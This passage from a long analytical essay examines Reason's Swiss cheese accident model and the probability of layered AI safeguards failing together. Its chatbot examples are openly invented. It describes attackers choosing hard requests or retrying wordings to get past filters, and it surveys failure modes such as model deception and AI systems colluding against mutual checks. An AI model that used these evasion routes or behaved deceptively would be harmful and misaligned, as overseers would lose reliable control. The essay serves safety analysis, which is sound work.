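This distinction also answers an argument that Dekker makes in his book *Safety Differently*. He holds that nobody can know enough about a workplace to predict its future, and he doubts the value of explaining accidents in retrospect for that reason. Hopkins replies that prevention doesn't require prediction. An investigator only has to find something that would have prevented the accident if it had been different, and that somebody could have controlled. (There are endless necessary causes that fail this condition. An injured worker would have been safe at home that day, but no employer can use that finding.)

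The comparison with Heinrich is a little stronger than Hopkins allows. Hopkins shows that Heinrich himself qualified the domino image by admitting that "many things may occur to break the chain." A person with faults may not act unsafely, and an unsafe act may not cause an accident. Hopkins treats this as a contradiction that makes the image worthless. But it also means that Heinrich's actual theory was a series of steps, each making the next more likely, and part of Reason's model fits that description. In the elaborated 1997 drawing, organisational decisions shape working conditions, working conditions provoke unsafe acts, and unsafe acts open holes. Even a paper that praises the idea of latent failures, *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, describes the investigator's job as tracing back along a "chain" of them.

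Dekker's tribute also traces Reason's "unsafe acts" to Heinrich, who used the same term, and describes them as necessary to complete an accident sequence. The term may well be Heinrich's, but Reason wrote in 2008 that unsafe acts by front-line staff "are not essential – though common". Hopkins gives the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents as examples, since both resulted from management decisions and neither crew did anything unsafe. Heinrich told engineers to concentrate on the unsafe act or mechanical hazard immediately before the accident, whereas Reason wanted them to look much further back.

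Some accidents do behave like dominoes. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are sometimes so interdependent that when one collapses, the rest follow, and he cites his own book on the Gulf of Mexico blowout as an example. A chatbot company could build barriers like this without noticing. To save computing power, it might have the output filter check an answer only if the input filter flagged the request as doubtful. A harmful request that the input filter misses would then bypass the output filter too. A Swiss cheese diagram would still show two slices, and a reader would expect the second to have its usual chance of stopping a harmful answer.

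### Whether the holes are independent

Hopkins writes that if barriers are independent and each rarely fails, the chance that all of them fail at once is exceedingly small. He adds that barriers often are not independent, and that this "is not the fault of the model". He thinks major accidents happen because the barriers that should have been in place were missing, not because an extremely improbable event occurred. In his view, an investigator who asks why they were missing will arrive at organisational causes, possibly only a few. If a few causes explain several missing barriers, they are common causes, meaning single conditions that make several layers fail together.

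Reason's definition of a latent condition leads to the same result, because it doesn't limit a condition to one layer. Suppose the chatbot company's managers bring the launch forward by a month. The team building the input filter drops its tests in less common languages, and the output filter's team reuses an old word list. The company has no time to hire a second reviewer, so its only reviewer gets forty seconds for each case. A single decision has weakened three layers, two of them directly and the third by making the reviewer more likely to slip. Learning that the early launch had weakened the input filter would therefore be a good reason to worry about the other two layers.

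Common causes can also come from outside the organisation. In AHRQ's example of surgery on the wrong side of the body, the protections include signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet and reviewing the record in the operating room. A patient who arrives unconscious and bleeding can't confirm the site with the surgeon, and the team may have little time to review the record. The emergency weakens both checks at once, even if different people normally carry them out.

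In his 2000 article, Reason described mishaps as "far from being random", because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. That errors recur doesn't quite establish that layers fail together. His Chernobyl example comes closer to showing that, since the operators there switched off one safety system after another.

The drawings differ on this point more than the texts do. In the elaborated 1997 version, the triangle sits under all four defences, so a reader can see that one organisational factor might affect several of them. In the streamlined version and the 2000 drawing, nothing connects the holes to one another. Hopkins is right that Reason's theory allows for dependence, but a reader who sees only the slices has no reason to suspect it, and that is a fault in the drawing most people use. Even the triangle doesn't show which holes share a cause, which a company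 would need to know before paying for another layer.

### Whether anything feeds back

The critics' strongest objection is to the one-way path. The 2000 drawing has a single arrow from hazards to losses. The elaborated 1997 version is less simple, because its workplace and organisational factors lie at right angles to the arrow. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* takes this as a sign that a simple linear sequence can't easily represent a system failure. But these factors only add influences on the defences. The 1997 version doesn't show what happens when people respond to those defences, or how a near miss changes the next management decision. Reason drew two-headed arrows for feedback in 1995, but left them out of the 1997 and 2000 versions.

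Dekker's tribute gives an example of what this leaves out. Some hospitals tried to prevent medication errors by protecting nurses from interruptions. They had nurses prepare drugs in a structure like a phone booth, or wear bright vests printed with DO NOT DISTURB. In the Swiss cheese model, the vest is an extra slice. But according to Dekker, nurses were interrupted more than before, because the vests made them easier for colleagues to find. He gives no figures, so the case doesn't show how often protections backfire. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and an analyst could not have worked it out from a diagram in which a hazard meets a fixed slice.

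Dekker also wanted an account of how an organisation gradually loosens its constraints until it has lost control. Reason seems to have felt the same need, because he once drew a little mouse nibbling at one of the layers. Dekker thought this left the model static, since it showed the result of erosion without explaining the process. The 2000 article does describe the holes as moving, but only partly explains why.

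The second half of the same article discusses feedback at length. Reason describes high reliability organisations, such as nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, which work in dangerous conditions but have fewer accidents than expected. People there keep adjusting to events, and their adjustments are among the most important safeguards. Experts on the spot take control during an emergency, and the normal hierarchy resumes afterwards. Staff rehearse failures, and when something goes wrong they look for reforms to the whole system instead of making a local repair. Reason understood that safety depends on this kind of adaptation, but his drawing on the previous page does not show it.

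Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model as systemic because it covers the whole organisation, including senior decision-makers as well as front-line staff. They suggest that it shows the influence of senior people better than the models of Jens Rasmussen, whose ideas about adaptation inspired many of the critics. This is a good defence of the model's scope, but Hollnagel used "systemic" for models in which causes and effects act on one another, and a model can cover an entire company without including any such interaction. Larouzee and Le Coze nearly concede this when they contrast Reason's loosely connected pathogens with Rasmussen's view that people adapt and circular causes produce patterns nobody planned.

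They would rather ask how the model influences practice than whether it is linear or systemic. Reason argued similarly in 2008 that there is no single right view of accidents and that practical usefulness matters more than a truth that is mostly unknowable. There is some evidence that the model is useful in this sense. In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) analysed a train derailment at Grayrigg in England with three methods: an Australian investigation model derived from Swiss cheese, a diagram method called AcciMap, and STAMP. The Australian model and AcciMap presented the findings more succinctly, while STAMP reflected systems theory more clearly. Underwood and Waterson concluded that Swiss cheese remained a viable model for accident analysis. However, they compared the methods on only one accident, whose outcome was already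 known. A developer choosing safeguards for a new system has to think of the interactions before an accident happens, and a model that doesn't represent interactions is less useful for that.

Reason had his own reservations, which differed from the critics'. In 1997 he wrote that the pendulum "may have swung too far" towards tracing causes that were remote from the accident in time and place. Young and colleagues (2004), whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, later warned that rigid use of the model could become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" where ordinary human error explained more. They worried that investigators looked too far into the organisation, while Leveson argued that the model left it out altogether. Both complaints may accurately describe how people have used the model.

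Motives don't help much in deciding who is right. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that consultants could make money by replacing Reason's model with a new one. They also report that Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting firm whose clients included British Airways and British Petroleum. Hopkins thinks that ambitious theorists make a name in their field by criticizing its leading figures. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the drawing contains feedback.

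### What people take from the drawing

Larouzee and Le Coze mainly complain that the critics attack only the 2000 drawing and neglect the fuller versions. Leveson, at least, can't have done so because she hadn't read them, since Hopkins says she had read the 1997 book. More importantly, the complaint has little force if people use the 2000 drawing without supplying what it leaves out.

Thomas Perneger, a physician at the University Hospitals of Geneva, tested how users interpret the model. He handed out a questionnaire at a 2004 conference on health care quality in Amsterdam and put the same questions online until January 2005. He received 159 usable replies and analysed the 85 from people who said they were "quite" or "very" familiar with the model. These respondents came from 31 countries, and about three quarters had recently worked in quality management. Each saw the 2000 drawing with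 the words "Hazards" and "Losses" hidden, then five statements on each of five topics, and could tick as many statements as they liked.

| Topic | Statement | Ticked by | Perneger's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | A barrier that protects patients | 71.8% | Compatible |
| Slice | A procedure that alleviates an error's consequences | 16.5% | Compatible |
| Hole | A weakness in defences | 63.5% | Compatible |
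| Hole | A latent error | 32.9% | Compatible |
| Hole | An unsafe act | 20.0% | Compatible |
| Arrow | The path from hazard to harm | 48.2% | Compatible |
| Arrow | The series of events leading to a medical error | 60.0% | Sometimes compatible |
| Arrow | A latent error turning into an active one | 28.2% | Incompatible |
| Active error | One of the holes | 30.6% | Compatible |
| Active error | The alignment of the holes | 32.9% | Incompatible |
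| Greater safety | Plugging a hole | 89.4% | Compatible |
| Greater safety | Adding a slice | 31.8% | Compatible |

Perneger scored 23 of the 25 statements, leaving out two that he considered ambiguous. Respondents earned a point for each compatible statement they ticked and each incompatible one they left blank. They averaged 15.3 points. Someone who answered at random would have averaged 11.5, and someone who ticked nothing would have scored 12, because 12 of the 23 statements were incompatible. On average, respondents ticked 5.3 of the 11 compatible statements. Those who said they were very familiar with the model did no better than those who said they were quite familiar.

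More than a quarter read the arrow as a latent error turning into an active one. This is the survey answer closest to the domino reading, because one failure becomes the next. The 60% who saw a series of events leading to an error also had a sequence in mind, though Perneger accepted this reading for cases where the error and the harm coincide. Only a third connected the holes with latent errors, so most of these professionals would have struggled to infer from the drawing that one old decision had opened several holes. These results are good evidence that the drawing doesn't convey Reason's theory by itself.

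The survey's respondents were volunteers, nobody had validated the questionnaire, and all of the questions were about medicine. Perneger also didn't ask whether the holes are independent, so his results can't show how many users assume they are. His own introduction suggests this assumption, though. He described the holes as opening and closing at random and wrote that the model draws attention to randomness as opposed to deliberate action, even though he also compared the 2000 drawing with three of Reason's earlier versions. He thought the model might have become too simple to promote safety, and suggested going back to the 1997 version or to one from 1995 that others had adapted for clinical incidents.

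### The criticism in writing about AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) bring the argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies the study of industrial disasters to AI systems. The title alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car safety, and AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of model performance. Kroll and colleagues mention the Swiss cheese model in a parenthesis, as an older model "in which failure is assumed to be random", and say that safety science has moved beyond it.

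This description of Reason's theory is wrong, and the parenthesis cites none of his work. Reason explained failures by decisions and working conditions, and he thought people could find latent conditions before an accident. The description is much more accurate for the version of the model in circulation, which Perneger described in almost the same words.

Some of the confusion arises because "random" can mean either unpredictable or independent. Two lamps on one circuit may go out unpredictably but still go out together. The holes in Reason's model are unpredictable in roughly this way. They line up only for a moment, but a single latent condition may have opened several of them. Kroll and colleagues' criticism would be fair to someone who used the model and assumed that unpredictable holes were independent.

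Kroll and colleagues' own account of disasters is closer to Reason's than the parenthesis suggests. They list conditions that precede disasters and that they find throughout the technology industry, including constant rush, weak internal controls, short-term financial thinking and a culture that discourages bad news. Reason would have called all of these latent conditions. Like Reason, they use the Challenger accident as a leading example.

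Kroll and colleagues disagree with him about what has to go wrong for an accident to happen. They treat safety as an emergent property, which belongs to the whole system and can't be determined from its components alone. An accident can therefore happen even when every component does what its designers specified. One of their examples is a machine learning model that American health care providers used to choose patients for extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because of inequalities, Black patients spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem.

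That case is hard to represent with the Swiss cheese model. The harm came from the developers' choice to predict costs, not from an outside hazard that got past the defences, and predicting costs more accurately would not have removed it. Adding a slice for a fairness check and saying it had a hole would name the fault without explaining it. The chatbot company's weekly retraining presents the same difficulty. The filter learns correctly from the decisions it receives, and the managers respond sensibly to a shorter queue, but together they make the system less safe.

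Kroll and colleagues write that many of the usual safety measures, including alignment training, adversarial training, red teaming and filters, reflect a confusion between safety and better functionality. They cite the international AI safety reports as examples of this approach. Citing Dobbe (2025), they add that such measures end up shifting responsibility onto front-line developers and end users. They also argue, citing Raji and Dobbe (2023), that AI safety is as much a social and organisational matter as safety in older industries. The charge of confusion seems too strong for a filter that does stop poison recipes. It is easier to accept their more careful claim that good components are necessary but don't establish that the system is safe.

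They also recommend designing hazards out of a system so that it needs fewer controls. The Swiss cheese model does little to prompt designers to do this, because its diagram starts with the hazard already present.

One habit they criticise does assume that failures are independent. Organisations often estimate the risk of a disaster by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components, sometimes taking the manufacturer's word for them, and then ignore the risk because the result is so small. An engineer can do this without having seen a Swiss cheese drawing, but the drawing's row of separate slices makes the multiplication look natural.

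## What independent holes mean in probability

Multiplying the layers' failure rates, a habit that Kroll and colleagues criticise, gives the right answer when the layers fail independently but can be badly wrong when they don't. Writers on AI safeguards seldom calculate the size of the error. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

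Without its human reviewer, the chatbot from the earlier example has three layers: the input filter, the refusal training and the output filter. Suppose the company tests each layer alone on a large sample of harmful requests, and each fails on 10% of them. This figure and the chatbot's other failure rates below are invented. The company wants to know how many harmful requests will get past all three layers.

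### The exact rule

The answer is the joint failure probability, and one rule for it holds however the layers are related:

P(all three fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed) × P(third fails, given that the first two failed)

The last two factors are conditional probabilities, which count only the cases where the earlier layers have already failed. If the input filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, the company needs to know how often the refusal training fails on those 100, which a test on all 1,000 doesn't measure. If the refusal training fails on 10 of them, and the output filter fails on one of those 10, one request in 1,000 (0.1%) gets through. Here each layer's conditional failure rate equals its overall failure rate, which is what independence means, so multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 gives the same figure.

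*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* uses an example to show how much independence matters. Instead of one technique that fails with probability 0.01, a developer uses ten that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, meaning that each fails exactly when the others do. In the correlated case, the ten techniques together are ten times as likely to fail as the single technique they replaced.

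Real layers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. For two layers with failure rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint rate in terms of the correlation ρ between their failures:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product of the layers' failure rates, and the second corrects it for correlation. For two of the chatbot's layers, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the joint failure rate, from 1% to 1.9%. With three or more layers, the joint rate depends on why the layers fail together as well as on the correlations between pairs.

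### A cause that disables every layer

One reason layers fail together is a common cause. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) traces such failures to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause. In the chatbot, the cause might be a fault that sends some requests to a test server, where an early copy of the model runs without refusal training or filters. The coupling mechanism is the router that all requests pass through.

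Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, the simplest of four methods in the textbook chapter *Common Cause Failures*. The model, explained in ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, attributes a fraction of each component's failures, called beta, to the common cause and treats the rest as random. Suppose that each layer fails on 10% of harmful requests and that a tenth of those failures come from the routing fault. The fault then makes all three layers fail together on 1% of harmful requests. The remaining failures coincide on less than 0.1%. In total, all three layers fail on about 1.1% of harmful requests, roughly eleven times the rate for independent layers.

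Each layer protects less once the earlier ones have failed. If the input filter fails, the chance that the refusal training also fails rises from 10% to 18%. If both fail, the chance that the output filter fails is 59%, because a request that has got past two layers has quite likely gone to the test server. A fourth layer behind the same router would lower the joint failure rate only from 1.1% to 1.0%, and adding more layers could never bring it below 1%. Fixing the router would remove most of the risk without adding a layer.

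In its basic form, the model assumes that a shared cause disables every layer or none. This assumption fits a routing fault better than a word list shared by two filters. The model also needs a value for beta. Shorthill and colleagues note that most common-cause models take such values from operating records, and a company with a new set of safeguards has few of those.

### Requests that are hard for every layer

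Layers can also fail together even when every part works as designed, because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose 5% of the harmful requests are hard, perhaps because they combine a rare language with a fictional setting. Each layer fails on 90% of the hard requests and on about 5.8% of the rest. Each layer still fails on about 10% of harmful requests overall, so testing each layer separately would give the company the same results as before.

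Suppose also that the layers fail independently on any given request. If the company knew that a request was hard, learning that the input filter had missed it wouldn't change the output filter's chance of missing it. But the company doesn't know which requests are hard, and a failure is evidence that a request is hard. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the input filter misses 100, of which 45 are hard. The refusal training fails on about 44 of those 100, and more than 90% of the 44 are hard. The output filter then fails on about 37 of the 44. All three layers therefore fail on about 3.7% of harmful requests, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent across all requests.

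A fourth layer of the same kind lowers this only to 3.3%, because nearly all the requests that reach it are hard and it fails on 90% of those. Ten such layers would still let through 1.7%.

This idea comes from research on software for uses such as flight control. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer takes a majority vote among the results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, imagined a whole population of programmers who might write the program. For each input, they defined the proportion of that population whose programs would fail on it. They proved that separately written programs fail independently, on average, only if this proportion is the same for practically every input. For two programs, the result is:

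P(both fail) = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

For two of the chatbot's layers, the probability of joint failure is 0.01 + 0.034, or about 4.4%. A variance can't be negative, so in this model multiplying their failure rates can only underestimate joint failure. A low failure rate doesn't make the layers independent, because independence depends on how much the rate varies from one input to another.

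Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely and always apply to both coins together, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The gap can be much wider in software. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single program failed on about two inputs in 10,000. Five programs would have brought the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it took seventeen when some inputs were harder than others.

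*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, gives a smaller example with five possible inputs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself gives a 0.0034% chance that two such programs will fail together, but the true figure is 0.37%. Adding the second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures.

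There is some evidence that AI classifiers behave as this model assumes. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) queried eight classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts. With the prompt held fixed, the answers departed detectably from independence on only one of the 20, about as many as chance would produce. Any dependence across prompts would then come mainly from shared difficulty. However, the test covered only 20 prompts, and answers to other kinds of prompt might depend on one another.

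Better test scores can also mislead when attacks vary in difficulty. Suppose the company trains each layer on ordinary attacks until it catches all of them, but makes no progress on the hard 5%. Each layer's failure rate falls from 10% to 4.5%. Multiplying the three rates would predict a joint rate below 0.01%, but the actual rate stays at almost 3.7%, because ordinary attacks hardly ever got past all three layers even before the training. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, gave a related warning that some kinds of testing make each program more reliable but leave the programs less diverse. A company that repairs all its safeguards against the same collection of known attacks could run into the same problem.

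### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every program came from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that an input could be hard for one method and easy for another. In their model, the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (first method's average rate × second method's average rate) + covariance of the two failure rates

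The covariance is positive if both methods tend to do badly on the same inputs. It is negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly, and the pair then performs better than two independent layers would.

For example, each of the chatbot's layers could have a different 5% of requests that it handles badly, with no overlap. The input filter might fail more often on rare languages, the refusal training on fiction and the output filter on nicknames for chemicals. Each layer still fails on 10% of requests overall, but all three now fail together on only about 0.06%.

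*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) proposes expressing such differences as the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint failure rate if each failed at the geometric mean of the actual layers' rates. The last column of the table gives this number for the chatbot.

| How the layers' failures are related | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers | Three layers are worth |
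|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer has its own hard requests | 0.8% | 0.06% | 0.004% | 3.2 independent layers |
| Independent | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3.0 |
| A common cause behind a tenth of failures | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| The same requests are hard for all | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |

Every layer in the table fails on 10% of requests, so the company can't learn which row it is in by testing layers one at a time. The fourth row is plausible. Yang found two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and both missed 5.2%, whereas multiplying their miss rates predicted 1.1%. Assuming the first row would be rash. Littlewood and Miller showed that negative covariance is possible, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They thought positive covariance more likely, even between different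 methods.

A layer with different weaknesses can be worth adding even if it is less reliable. Suppose the company has two layers from the fourth row, which together miss 4.4% of harmful requests. A third layer of the same kind, with its 10% failure rate, lowers this to 3.7%. A cruder safeguard that failed on 30% of requests, hard and easy alike, would lower it to 1.3%. This supports the advice in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failures to a more dependable one that fails where the others do. But a different safeguard can be too weak to be the better choice. If it failed on 85% of all requests, the company would do slightly better with another layer of the old kind.

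Some designers try to correct for this dependence. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, first multiplies the layers' failure rates under what it calls "idealized independence". It then adjusts the result, because an attack that evades one layer that judges a text's meaning may also evade others that do. A setting between 0 and 1 moves the estimate from the independent figure towards the failure rate of the worst layer. For the chatbot's three layers, a setting of 0.5 gives 1%. In the case of shared hard requests, the setting would have to be about 0.78 to give the true 3.7%, although the correlation between any two of the layers is only 0.37. The formula is useful for checking how sensitive an estimate is to dependence between the layers, but it can't measure that dependence.

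### Limits that hold without any assumption

A company that knows only each layer's failure rate can still put limits on the joint rate, which is how often all the layers fail together. The joint rate can't be higher than the failure rate of the most reliable layer. To find the lower limit, the company adds up the failure rates and subtracts one less than the number of layers. If the result is negative, the limit is zero. Two layers that each fail on 60% of requests must fail together on at least 20%, because their failure rates add up to 120%. For the chatbot's three layers, the joint rate could be anything from 0 to 10%.

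These limits are useful for assessing Radpour's (2026) argument about laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. Radpour criticises a benchmark whose creators judged current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. He argues that such a model could still help as a second check on a human researcher, and he redraws Reason's slices with an added AI layer. In his main example, the human finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds "a different and overlapping 70%". He puts their joint failure rate at 6.0%, so that together they find 94%.

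Out of 100 hazards, the human misses 20 and the AI misses 30. If the AI's 30 include all of the human's 20, the joint failure rate is 20% and the AI has added nothing. If the AI finds all 20 hazards the human missed, the rate is zero. From these miss rates alone, we can conclude only that the pair will find between 80% and 100% of the hazards. Radpour's 6.0% is 0.2 × 0.3, which assumes that the AI finds 14 of the 20 hazards the human missed. He also multiplies the miss rates in his other two scenarios. With a correlation of 0.3 between the human's and the AI's misses, the joint rate would be 11.5%, nearly double his 6.0%.

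Radpour supports the assumption by pointing out that a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is a good reason to expect its errors to have different causes from a person's, but both can still miss the same hazard. A tired researcher might overlook a build-up of static electricity, one of Radpour's examples, and leave it out of the description given to the AI, which would then have little chance of finding it. Radpour does say that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to wrong AI output, and he asks for benchmarks that measure joint detection and error correlation, which his projected figures would need.

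He also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. If the AI introduced no errors of its own and doctors accepted every correction, it missed 12 of every 22 errors that doctors would have made alone, or 55%. The laboratory calculation assumes 30%. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, and without the AI's own error rate nobody can tell whether the clinical errors were independent. But the calculation does need this kind of evidence about how often the AI misses errors that people make.

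Radpour's main point still holds, because an AI that finds 70% of hazards can be a valuable second check. In his scenario, a tired researcher finds only half the hazards. Adding the AI guarantees an improvement if the researcher acts on every warning, because the pair then misses at most 30%. All of these bounds also assume that people look for hazards as carefully with the AI as they did without it, which may not be true if they rely on it too much.

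### When an attacker chooses the request

So far, this section has assumed that requests arrive at random. Eckhardt and Lee state this assumption explicitly in their model, where inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that describes normal use. This is reasonable for flight control software, because conditions such as the weather aren't chosen to make the program fail. Littlewood and colleagues add that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, so the same program can be much less reliable for a different set of users. Attackers are one such set, because they pick the inputs most likely to make the program fail.

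In the chatbot with shared hard requests, the joint failure rate of 3.7% is an average over all requests, 95% of which are ordinary. An attacker who has learned what a hard request looks like sends only hard ones. The same three layers then each fail on 90% of the attacker's requests, and all three fail together on 73%.

Even an attacker who knows nothing about the safeguards can keep trying. If fifty different wordings count as fifty random draws, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5% for independent layers, 42% for layers with the common cause and 85% for layers with shared hard requests. If the company closed the account after five tries, the 85% would fall to 17%. Without such a limit, the average rate hardly matters, because the attacker needs to find only one request that gets past all three layers.

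Yang notes the same limit on his own measurements, which cover a fixed set of actions that nobody had adapted to the safeguards. He warns that an attacker who knows a filter's rules can write an action that none of them matches. A stack that protects as well as two independent layers on his test could protect a company under attack much less.

It would be a mistake to conclude that layers always do worse against an attacker than their average rates suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that people tend to confuse:

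- how often the same harmful goals succeed when the attacker tailors a separate prompt to each safeguard
- how often two safeguards fail on the same prompt
- how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack in operation

None of these can substitute for another. An attacker might defeat every safeguard separately and still struggle to write one prompt that defeats them all. For example, a filter that blocks odd-looking strings of characters forces the attacker to write fluent text, but fluency doesn't help against a filter that judges meaning. The safeguards also run in sequence, so one layer can change the text that the next receives. To learn how well its safeguards resist attackers when combined, the chatbot company would have to let skilled testers attack the whole stack, then report their success rate, what they knew, and how many attempts they had.

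### Why a dependent layer can still be worth adding

Dependent layers can still be useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces joint failure whenever it blocks anything the first one lets through. In the chatbot with shared hard requests, the second layer cuts the failure rate from 10% to 4.4%. This is a much smaller reduction than we would expect from multiplying the layers' failure rates, but the second layer still stops more than half of the harmful requests that the first one missed.

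Experiments with separately written software support this reply. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STAMP, published a test of 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and critics of N-version programming have often cited this result. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that when Knight and Leveson combined the versions in threes and took a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times more reliable than single versions. The results varied widely, and some single versions were more reliable than some groups of three. Littlewood and colleagues also describe another experiment, in which a second version masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone.

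In the chatbot, any one layer can block a request, so adding a layer can't increase the number of harmful requests that get through unless it weakens the others. This guarantee doesn't hold if the layers vote. Eckhardt and Lee showed that extra versions of a program make a majority vote worse on inputs where more than half of the programmers go wrong. If the company replaced its stack with three classifiers and blocked a request only when at least two flagged it, 97% of the hard requests would get through, compared with 90% for a single classifier. Companies still have a reason to consider voting, because letting any layer block a request adds false alarms. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, together they could block as many as 6%.

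Even a layer that helps may not be the best use of the money. Littlewood and colleagues argue that two different versions of a piece of software are better than two copies of the same one, but that a single version built to a higher standard may be better value than a pair. The chatbot company could spend its budget on a fourth layer, which would lower the joint rate from 3.7% to 3.3%. If it could instead halve one existing layer's failure rate on hard requests, from 90% to 45%, the joint rate would fall to 1.8%. To choose between them, the company needs to know how each option performs on the requests that its current safeguards miss.

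## Testing whether AI safeguards fail together

A company has to test a new layer on the requests that its current safeguards miss to learn how the layer handles those requests. It can't run that test if the layer is only a proposal or the danger lies in future AI systems, but it can still work out the conditions in which each safeguard would fail and see which safeguards share those conditions. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai do this for seven alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Other researchers have run experiments, mostly on things that only resemble a stack of safeguards, such as programs written from the same specification or language models that answer the same exam questions.

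### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They looked for general failure modes, which could affect techniques that work in very different ways, because these could defeat several layers at once. They chose seven:

- Safety tax: developers can't or won't pay what the technique costs, for instance in lost performance.
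- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in its training, a model begins to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work turns out to be hardly easier than producing it.
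- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

Three of the seven techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In learning from AI feedback, another model rates the answers according to written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the strong model will do better than the supervisor.

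The other four would change more. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

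The table shows which failure modes apply to which technique. A dagger marks an entry that Dung and Mai's own text contradicts.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
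| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No † | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes † |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No † | No † | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear † | No | Unclear | No | No | No |

Dung and Mai filled in the table by reasoning about whether each condition would undermine each technique, citing research where they could. For example, they count extreme capability as a failure mode for human feedback because people can't accurately rate work far beyond their own skill. They don't count collusion, because no second AI system takes part in the rating. They ran no experiments, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain".

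The rows for AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are identical, and the row for human feedback differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this to the training process that all three techniques share, and conclude that relying on these three alone is risky. But some of the similarity comes from their sensible guess that the same arguments apply to more than one technique. They carried several entries over from human feedback to the other two, and they assumed that AI feedback would not prevent emergent misalignment because it changes a model in much the same way as human feedback does.

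Bad generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI, which doesn't depend on alignment training. Scientist AI also has the fewest failure modes in the table, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept its high safety tax. They therefore favour combining debate with representation engineering. Debate is the only technique in the table that resists deception without a high safety tax, as formal results suggest that honest debaters can win. Representation engineering avoids most of debate's other failure modes, so bad generalisation is the only one that clearly affects both.

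The case for this pair is weaker than the table makes it look, because a "no" means only that a condition doesn't undermine the technique, which may still be weak. In five of the seven conditions, only one of the two techniques is left. For example, safety depends on representation engineering alone if the debaters collude, and on debate alone if the model is deceptive. Dung and Mai acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice or fits into current training.

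### Where the table and the text disagree

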